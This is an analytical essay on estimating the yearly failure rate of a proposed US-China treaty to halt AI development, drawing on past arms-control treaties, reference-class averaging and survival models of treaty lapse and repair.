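An agreement between the United States and China to halt AI development would be a treaty, an American commitment abroad, an arms control agreement and a limit on what rival great powers may build. Past agreements of these kinds have failed at very different rates, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases whose failure rate they will apply to the new case. Making this choice is known as the reference-class problem. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that anything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them, and the narrowest class, past agreements to halt AI development, has no cases at all.

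### The agreement to forecast

The failure rate also depends on the terms of the agreement. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is specific enough to compare with past cases.

| Term | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Parties | As many states as possible, under an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China |
| Limits | No training of AI models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence |
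| Verification | Tracking of AI chips, monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardized the country's supreme interests; the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
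| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

These terms are demanding. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

Small changes in the text can also move the agreement into a different class. In the first draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so while the council has two members, either could veto an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same withdrawal article, but its council has 15 states and approves inspections by majority vote. The first draft resembles a Soviet-American missile treaty, and the second is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

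### AI agreements in 2026

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI development appears to exist, so there is no record of such limits from which to estimate a failure rate.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a binding treaty. It had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states. In September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would not stop anyone from building more capable systems.

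The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Without a text, an analyst would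 struggle to decide whether either side had broken it.

The White House accord that several AI executives signed in September is voluntary, and it is between a government and companies, not between states. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times) describes it as mainly self-regulation. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

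All of this evidence is about whether states will conclude an AI agreement. It is almost no help in estimating how long one would last, so the yearly failure rate has to be estimated from agreements in other fields.

### The candidate classes

The table lists the main candidates, using rates from earlier sections.

| Reference class | What counts as failure | Estimated yearly rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
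| All treaty memberships | A member leaves | 0.03–0.19% | Membership-year |
| Seven multilateral weapons bans | The whole ban ends | 0.17% | Agreement-year |
| US treaties | The treaty ends for any reason | 0.5% | Agreement-year |
| All US international agreements | The agreement ends for any reason | 1.2% | Agreement-year |
| Six American and Soviet or Russian missile treaties | A party withdraws | 2.4% | Agreement-year |
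| Bilateral military alliances | A member violates or abandons the alliance | 2.7% | Alliance-year |
| Great-power strategic limits (the missile treaties plus four interwar naval treaties) | A party withdraws | 3.5% | Agreement-year |
| The four naval treaties alone | A party withdraws | Almost 10% | Agreement-year |

For an agreement with two pivotal parties, the first row converts to about 0.06% to 0.4% a year. Even after this conversion, the highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest.

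Failure rates are lowest where membership requires little of states and highest where states gave up weapons they wanted, as we would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow and deep agreements. This is a reason to give the strategic limits more weight than their small number of cases would otherwise justify.

### Features that decide resemblance

Seven features of an AI agreement seem likely to affect its failure rate. Only the first two have much numerical support.

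Each additional pivotal party raises the failure rate. If each party has a 1.2% yearly chance of leaving, which is half the missile-treaty rate, an agreement with two pivotal parties has a yearly failure rate of 2.4%, and one with five has a rate of 5.9%. An AI agreement would have at least two. It could have more, because Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The number of parties also affects how an agreement fails. Wasil and colleagues compared five security regimes to draw lessons for AI and found that bodies that need consensus can become gridlocked. For example, Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. Two-party treaties avoid gridlock but are exposed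 to any crisis between the two parties, as New START was after Russia invaded Ukraine.

A larger gain from defecting should raise the failure rate. The landmine convention supports this, since every member that left borders Russia and had a strong reason to want mines again. The gain from breaking an AI halt could be far larger if a government believed that superintelligence would give it a lasting advantage. The gain might also come quickly. Scher and colleagues would let existing AI chips stay in use under monitoring, and they acknowledge the concern that a country could then break out fast and leave others little time to respond. If states instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

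Verification is harder to judge. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, a neutron detector could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. The draft agreement partly avoids this problem because its inspectors would mostly track chips, which are physical, expensive and necessary in large numbers. The inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing and whether anyone was doing banned research.

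The Uppsala inspection studies can help in designing such a system. Chennery and colleagues found that international inspectors usually had access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other examined particular items in more depth. An AI agreement might need both, to search for hidden data centres and to check how known chips are being used. But the study did not test whether either kind of inspection makes agreements last. Miars and colleagues don't report a result on durability either, although their scores could help an analyst find past agreements with similarly intrusive inspections. Good verification should reduce secret violations, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what it finds. Investigators established that Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. But as Wasil and colleagues recount, the main penalty from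 the convention's own organization was the suspension of Syria's rights there in 2021, and Russia's vetoes blocked action at the UN Security Council.

Civilian use probably raises the failure rate, because a halt on AI would cost companies and consumers something every year, whereas intercontinental missiles have no commercial use. But the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons also cover technologies with large civilian industries, and together they have lost at most one member. Those treaties let civilian industry grow and even help it. The AI draft, however, would forbid the more capable general models that the industry most wants to sell, while allowing existing models and specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Civilian industry can also weaken inspections. The United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly out of concern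 for proprietary information.

Technological progress should raise the failure rate as the agreement ages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after about four years a training run at the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that required 10^24 at the start. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress. This is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs and lets a technical body lower the thresholds. Evidence from older treaties is anecdotal. Wasil and colleagues note that New START struggled to deal with hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention with synthetic biology,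 but neither ended for that reason.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, so an AI halt has more potential violators and faces domestic lobbying. But frontier AI research requires rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, which is few enough for governments to monitor. No dataset compares agreements that restrain companies with agreements that restrain armies, so we can only guess whether private development raises or lowers the failure rate.

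The exit terms are stricter than those in any of the missile treaties, and a state that left could still face military action if it resumed dangerous work. This should reduce formal withdrawals, but a government could cheat secretly or ignore the exit rules. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty despite its two-year notice period. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

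### Combining the classes

A forecaster does not have to choose a single class. One method is to give each class a weight and average the rates on a logarithmic scale:

log h = w₁ log h₁ + w₂ log h₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1. The logarithm is useful when rates differ by large factors, because the highest rate would otherwise dominate. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 0.2% and 3.5% is 1.9%, while the log-scale average is 0.8%.

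Take four classes: treaty memberships (0.2%, for an agreement with two pivotal parties), US treaties (0.5%), all US agreements (1.2%) and great-power strategic limits (3.5%). Suppose the weights are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The strategic limits get the most because they are the only one of the four in which rivals gave up major weapons. The log-scale average is then

0.2^0.1 × 0.5^0.1 × 1.2^0.2 × 3.5^0.6 ≈ 1.7% a year

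The result changes a good deal under other weights.

| Treaty memberships | US treaties | All US agreements | Strategic limits | Log-scale average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The choice between the two averages depends on what the weights mean. If the forecaster believes the agreement will fail at the same rate as one of the classes, and each weight is the chance that its class is the right one, the ordinary average gives the chance of failure in the first year. If the forecaster thinks the true rate lies somewhere between the classes' rates, and that each is a rough guide to it, the log-scale average is more suitable. For an AI agreement the ordinary average may be safer, since it gives more weight to the possibility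 that the agreement is as fragile as the worst class.

These averages ignore how much data each class contains, and they treat overlapping classes as separate. US treaties, for instance, are also US agreements. A hierarchical model deals with the first problem. It assumes that the classes have different rates but that the rates come from a common distribution, so a class with little data moves towards the overall average and a class with a lot of data barely moves. In the simplest version, with k failures in T years,

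estimated rate = (k + mT₀) / (T + T₀)

where m is the average rate across all classes and T₀ is the number of years of evidence that the average counts for. The more the classes differ, the smaller T₀ should be. If m is 1.2% and the true rates typically differ from it by about as much again, T₀ is about 80 years.

With those values, the rate for the naval treaties, which had two withdrawals in 26 years, falls from a raw rate of almost 8% to 2.8%. The rate for the missile treaties, which had two in 104 years, falls only from 1.9% to 1.6%. Treating the two groups as one class gives four withdrawals in 129 years, and the rate falls from 3.1% to 2.4%. The rate for all US agreements hardly changes, because it comes from nearly 130,000 agreement-years. If the classes differed twice as much, T₀ would be about 20 years and the estimate for the strategic limits would be 2.8%.

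However, the model needs a sensible overall average, and choosing one raises the reference-class problem again. Pulling the estimated rate for naval treaties towards the rate for many tax and aviation agreements makes sense only if those agreements provide some evidence about restraint between rivals, and they probably provide a little. A rate of 2% to 3% a year is therefore a reasonable starting point for the chance that a pivotal party withdraws. The risk of secret violations and any adjustment for the features of AI would need to be added to this rate.

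### Objections to the comparison

Fujimoto and Benz accept that no historical analogy fully captures AI, and they list three differences from nuclear weapons: private companies lead the work, the product is digital, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They use the nuclear record anyway, partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify. Those are good reasons to start with it, but the differences make the estimate less certain than the statistical intervals suggest. An interval based on ten treaties accounts for chance variation in the number of failures, but not for the possibility that the ten are poor comparisons for an AI agreement. Without the record, a government deciding whether to rely on a halt would still have to assume some failure rate, and it would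 have less evidence for it.

The objection about time is more damaging. The failure rates are per calendar year, but if agreements fail because technology overtakes them, faster technological change should make them fail sooner. The two missile treaties the United States withdrew from had each lasted about 30 years. If AI changed as much in three years as missiles did in 30, and technology caused all the risk, a failure rate of 2.4% a year would become about 22% a year.

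Technology does not cause all of it, though. Elections, wars and changes of leader also end agreements, and faster chips do not make them more frequent. A forecaster can separate the two parts:

h = h(political) + s × h(technical)

where s is how many times faster the relevant technology moves. If half of the 2.4% is technical, the rate is 4.8% when s is 3 and about 13% when s is 10. Nobody has measured the split. A halt would also slow the very technology that threatens it, so s depends on how well the research ban works. If the ban works badly, the agreement could become unenforceable within a few years, and the historical rate would be much too low.

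Others might argue that the historical rates are too high, because fear of catastrophe would make states comply. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would gain by building it, and both would have little temptation to defect. The two governments do not believe this now. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. But they would probably not sign a halt unless they had become much more afraid, so a forecast for a signed agreement should assume more fear than there is today.

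It is uncertain how much shared fear would help. Both superpowers feared nuclear war, and the United States still left two missile treaties. Fear may also fade if the halt works and no disaster occurs. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Fear might lead a government that suspected cheating to abandon the agreement. Shared fear is a reason to lower the bottom of the range, perhaps to 1% a year, but not to assume that the agreement would be safe.

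Finally, an analyst can pick a class to suit a conclusion. Someone who favours a halt can cite the multilateral bans at 0.17% a year, and an opponent can cite the naval treaties at almost 10%. Choosing cases by a fixed rule prevents the most blatant cherry-picking. Josephine Schwab, another participant in the Uppsala research sprint, used such a rule in her study of what triggers an inspection. She kept agreements that covered nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, dated from 1963 onwards, and had the United States, Russia or China as a signatory.

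A clear rule can still give a misleading rate. Thirteen of the treaties in earlier sections appear to meet her criteria: the six missile treaties, the two limits on underground nuclear tests and five of the multilateral bans. If failure means the withdrawal of a great power, they have two failures in about 430 agreement-years, an estimated rate of 0.6% a year. That is a quarter of the rate for the missile treaties alone, mainly because the bans required the great powers to give up less. She designed her rule for a question about inspections, and a rule for forecasting durability would also have to account for what each treaty's most powerful members gave up. Analysts will disagree about how much that was, so a forecast should state its weights and show how the result changes under the weights an opponent would choose.

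## From a yearly rate to the chance of lasting for decades

At a constant failure rate of 2% a year, an agreement has a 13% chance of lasting 100 years and almost no chance of lasting 500. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of lasting falls toward zero over time, and higher rates make it fall faster. This suggests that a halt on AI development could only delay the outcome it is meant to prevent.

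### Whether every restraint must fail

People have made the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty" (The Strategist, *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, 2022). Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compares deterrence to Russian roulette. A player whose revolver has 600 chambers instead of six will live a hundred times as long on average, but will still die if he keeps playing. Hellman concludes that small daily risks make nuclear war virtually inevitable over a century. Whether he is right depends on how small the risks are. A risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of war in a century, and it takes about 3% a year to reach 95%.

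Whether failure is certain in the very long run depends on the sum of the yearly hazards. An agreement lasts forever only if it gets through every year, and when the hazards are small the chance of that is roughly

S(∞) ≈ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …))

An agreement has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its yearly hazards add up to a finite number and failure is not certain in any single year. A constant hazard of 2% adds two percentage points to the sum every year, so the sum grows without limit and the agreement must eventually fail.

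A hazard that falls fast enough gives a different answer. The Strategist quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. The risk is 1% in the first year, and each year it falls to 80% of what it was the year before. The total for all time is

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%

An agreement with these hazards would have a 95% chance of lasting forever, even though its hazard never reaches zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) expresses total hazard as "years at risk". In Garwin's example, the total hazard over all future years equals that of five years at the initial rate.

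A hazard can also fall every year and still add up to infinity. The Lindy formula from the section on ageing, α/t, falls too slowly for the sum to be finite, but a hazard proportional to 1/t^1.1 would fall just fast enough. When the sum is finite, some cases never fail, and *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that statisticians call their share the cure fraction. It is the immune share in the cure models described earlier.

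*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to human extinction. In its simplest model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so if all technological progress stopped, the hazard would stay above zero forever and catastrophe would be certain. This result concerns technology as a whole, so it does not directly apply to a permanent halt on AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up some technologies while discouraging others may lower the risk. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is also meant to be temporary.

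The hazard of a real treaty probably does not meet the condition. The evidence on ageing is mixed, and some causes of failure, such as war between the parties, never go away. Eubanks points out that even a tiny constant risk reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero. Suppose an agreement faces Garwin's falling hazard plus a constant 0.1% a year. It will eventually fail, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 35%, but its chance of lasting 50 years is still 90%. So the claim that every restraint eventually fails is probably true of treaties, but it barely helps in deciding whether to sign one.

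### How long the restraint has to last

The next table assumes a constant rate. Its last column gives the longest period that the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving.

| Yearly failure rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | Period with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 21 years |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 5 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 2 years |

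All three agreements will eventually fail, but a government that needs 20 years of restraint has good reason to rely on the one with a 0.5% yearly failure rate and little reason to rely on the one at 5%. A 90% chance of lasting 50 years requires a rate of about 0.2% a year. That is close to the estimate for multilateral weapons bans and less than a tenth of the estimate for missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

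Nobody knows how long a halt on AI would need to last. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions sets no date. It requires researchers to have solved problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for some years running.

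If the necessary work has a constant chance g of finishing in any year, and the agreement has a constant chance h of failing, then the chance that the work finishes first is

g / (g + h)

Suppose, for illustration, that the work takes 20 years on average, so that g is 5%. The chance that it finishes before the agreement fails is 91% at a yearly failure rate of 0.5%, 71% at 2% and 50% at 5%. The last figure is higher than the 36% chance of the agreement lasting a fixed 20 years because the work might finish early, which helps most when the failure rate is high.

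### Uncertainty about the rate

So far the calculations have treated the failure rate as known. For the six missile treaties, the Jeffreys estimate of 2.4% a year is the mean of a gamma distribution with a shape of 2.5 and a rate of 104. Averaging the chance of survival over the whole distribution gives

chance of lasting t years = (104 / (104 + t))^2.5

| Years | Treating 2.4% as certain | Averaging over the possible rates |
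|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 79% |
| 20 | 62% | 64% |
| 50 | 30% | 37% |
| 100 | 9% | 19% |

The two columns barely differ at ten years, but at 100 years one is twice the other. A simpler case shows why. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3.8%, which also averages 2.4%. The chance of lasting 50 years is 61% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, for an average of 37%. At exactly 2.4% it is only 30%. A low rate raises long-run survival by more than an equally likely high rate reduces it, because survival at the high rate cannot fall below zero. (In mathematical terms, survival is a convex function of the rate, and the result is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

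The boost depends on the rate being unknown but the same every year. If the rate switched at random between 1% and 3.8% each year, the chance of lasting 50 years would fall back to 30%, because good and bad years would average out within each agreement's life.

A lifetime with a gamma-distributed failure rate follows a Lomax distribution. *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) gives the formula for its hazard, which here is 2.5 / (104 + t), where t is the number of years without a failure. The hazard is 2.4% a year at the start and 1.6% after 50 years. As with Gott's rule, the estimate falls only because survival is evidence of a low rate. It falls too slowly for its sum over all future years to be finite, so the chance of lasting forever is still zero.

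The 37% is uncertain and depends partly on the choice of prior. With a flat prior instead of the Jeffreys prior, the exponent becomes 3 and the chance of lasting 50 years falls to 31%, almost the same as in the simple calculation. Across the 95% interval for the yearly rate, from 0.4% to 6.2%, that chance falls from 82% to 5%. A forecast should report this range along with the average.

### Restraint after an agreement ends

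A treaty can end while the behaviour it required continues. For example, both governments promised to keep observing SALT I's limits after it expired. Their promise does not prove that they complied, and it required fairly little change, since the limits were close to what each side already had.

The Congressional Research Service describes other cases. Russia stopped implementing the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007. In 2011 the United States stopped giving Russia data under the treaty but said it would not exceed the treaty's limits. It did not suspend its obligations until 2023. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on American nuclear tests in 1992. The Senate later rejected the treaty that would have made the ban permanent, but as of September 2025 every president since that vote had said the moratorium would continue.

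Restraint does not always outlast the agreement. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it promised to respect the limits only for the life of the treaty. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a missile the treaty had banned. It had earlier left the ABM Treaty to build the defences that treaty prohibited. A government that withdraws usually wants to do what the agreement forbids, but a treaty can expire while both sides are still content with its limits. Informal restraint is therefore probably more likely after a treaty expires than after a government withdraws.

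Half of the countries that withdraw from international organizations later rejoin, as noted earlier, and almost 80% of countries that an organization suspends come back, according to Good Authority. The absences can be long. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States left UNESCO in 1983 and returned in 2003, then left in 2018 and returned in 2023. It returned in 2023 partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence.

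Rivalry could make states less likely to return to a restraint agreement, because each side may use a lapse to build what the agreement prohibited and then be reluctant to give it up. The United States has not returned to either of the missile treaties it left. The rate at which states return to organizations is therefore a weak guide to how often they would repair an AI agreement, and it does not show how quickly they would repair one.

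### A model of lapse and repair

A simple model has two states, in force and lapsed. If h is the yearly rate of lapse and r is the yearly rate of repair, a restraint that starts in force has the following chance of being in force t years later:

P(t) = r / (h + r) + [h / (h + r)] × e^(−(h + r)t)

The second term approaches zero over time, so in the long run the restraint is in force for a share r / (h + r) of all years. The average lapse lasts 1/r years.

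With an illustrative lapse rate of 2% a year and a repair rate of 20% a year, the average lapse lasts five years. The restraint then has a 91% chance of being in force in year 50, but only a 36% chance of having been in force the whole time. The 91% figure depends on every lapse eventually ending. If half of all lapses were permanent, it would fall to 59%.

An average lapse of five years may be optimistic. After SALT I, binding limits on long-range offensive weapons lapsed for 17 years, and nobody knows how long the lapse that began in February 2026 will last.

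The share of time in force is a sensible measure for some agreements. A whale population can recover from a few years of hunting, so protection in 91% of years might be enough. If a dangerous AI system could do irreversible harm, what matters is whether anyone builds one during a lapse. The yearly rate of that outcome is

rate of harm = h × q

where q is the chance that someone builds a dangerous system before states repair the restraint. If building one takes d years from the start of the lapse, and repair comes at a constant rate r, then q is the chance that the lapse lasts longer than d years:

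q = e^(−rd)

The next table keeps the lapse rate of 2% and the average lapse of five years. All the inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Years needed to build a dangerous system | Chance of building it before repair | Yearly rate of harm | Chance of 50 years without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 5 | 37% | 0.7% | 69% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.3% | 87% |

The lapse rate is the same in every row, yet the chance of avoiding harm for 50 years ranges from 44% to 87%. That chance therefore depends on the technology and on how quickly governments react, as well as on the failure rate estimated from old treaties. The formula leaves out secret projects that succeed while the agreement is still in force, and their rate would have to be added.

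### Whether short lapses are survivable

There are good reasons to expect q to be high. The AI chips that the draft agreement leaves in use might let a country move fast after a lapse. A government planning to leave could also prepare in advance, so it might finish a dangerous system much sooner after the lapse than if it had started from nothing.

A lapse is also harder to repair once such a system exists. The parties to a missile treaty can destroy missiles they built during a lapse, but people can copy a trained AI model and hide the copies. Scher and colleagues note that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would need to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures.

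Even a lapse in which nobody builds anything dangerous could make the next lapse worse. If research resumed at the pace described earlier, the computing needed for a given level of AI capability would fall more than 200-fold in five years, and a restored agreement would have to police much smaller groups of chips. The model holds q constant, but it would probably rise with each lapse.

On the other hand, governments could lengthen the building time, perhaps to the decade or more mentioned earlier, by scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. A lapse of a year or two would then leave little chance of disaster. But if lapses lasted 17 years on average, the chance of someone building a dangerous system before the agreement was repaired would be 56% even with a ten-year building time.

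Informal restraint would also lower q. If governments kept to the old limits in half of all lapses, as the superpowers promised to do after SALT I, the rate of harm would halve. Governments might also repair a lapse sooner if it frightened them, though this would help only if the fright came before the harm. The Strategist argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962.

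In this model, doubling the building time reduces the rate of harm more than halving the lapse rate does only if building already takes more than about 70% as long as the average lapse. When lapses average five years and building takes five years, halving the lapse rate cuts the rate of harm from 0.74% to 0.37% a year, while doubling the building time cuts it to 0.27%. If building takes only one year, halving the lapse rate cuts the rate of harm from 1.6% to 0.8%, but doubling the building time cuts it only to 1.3%.
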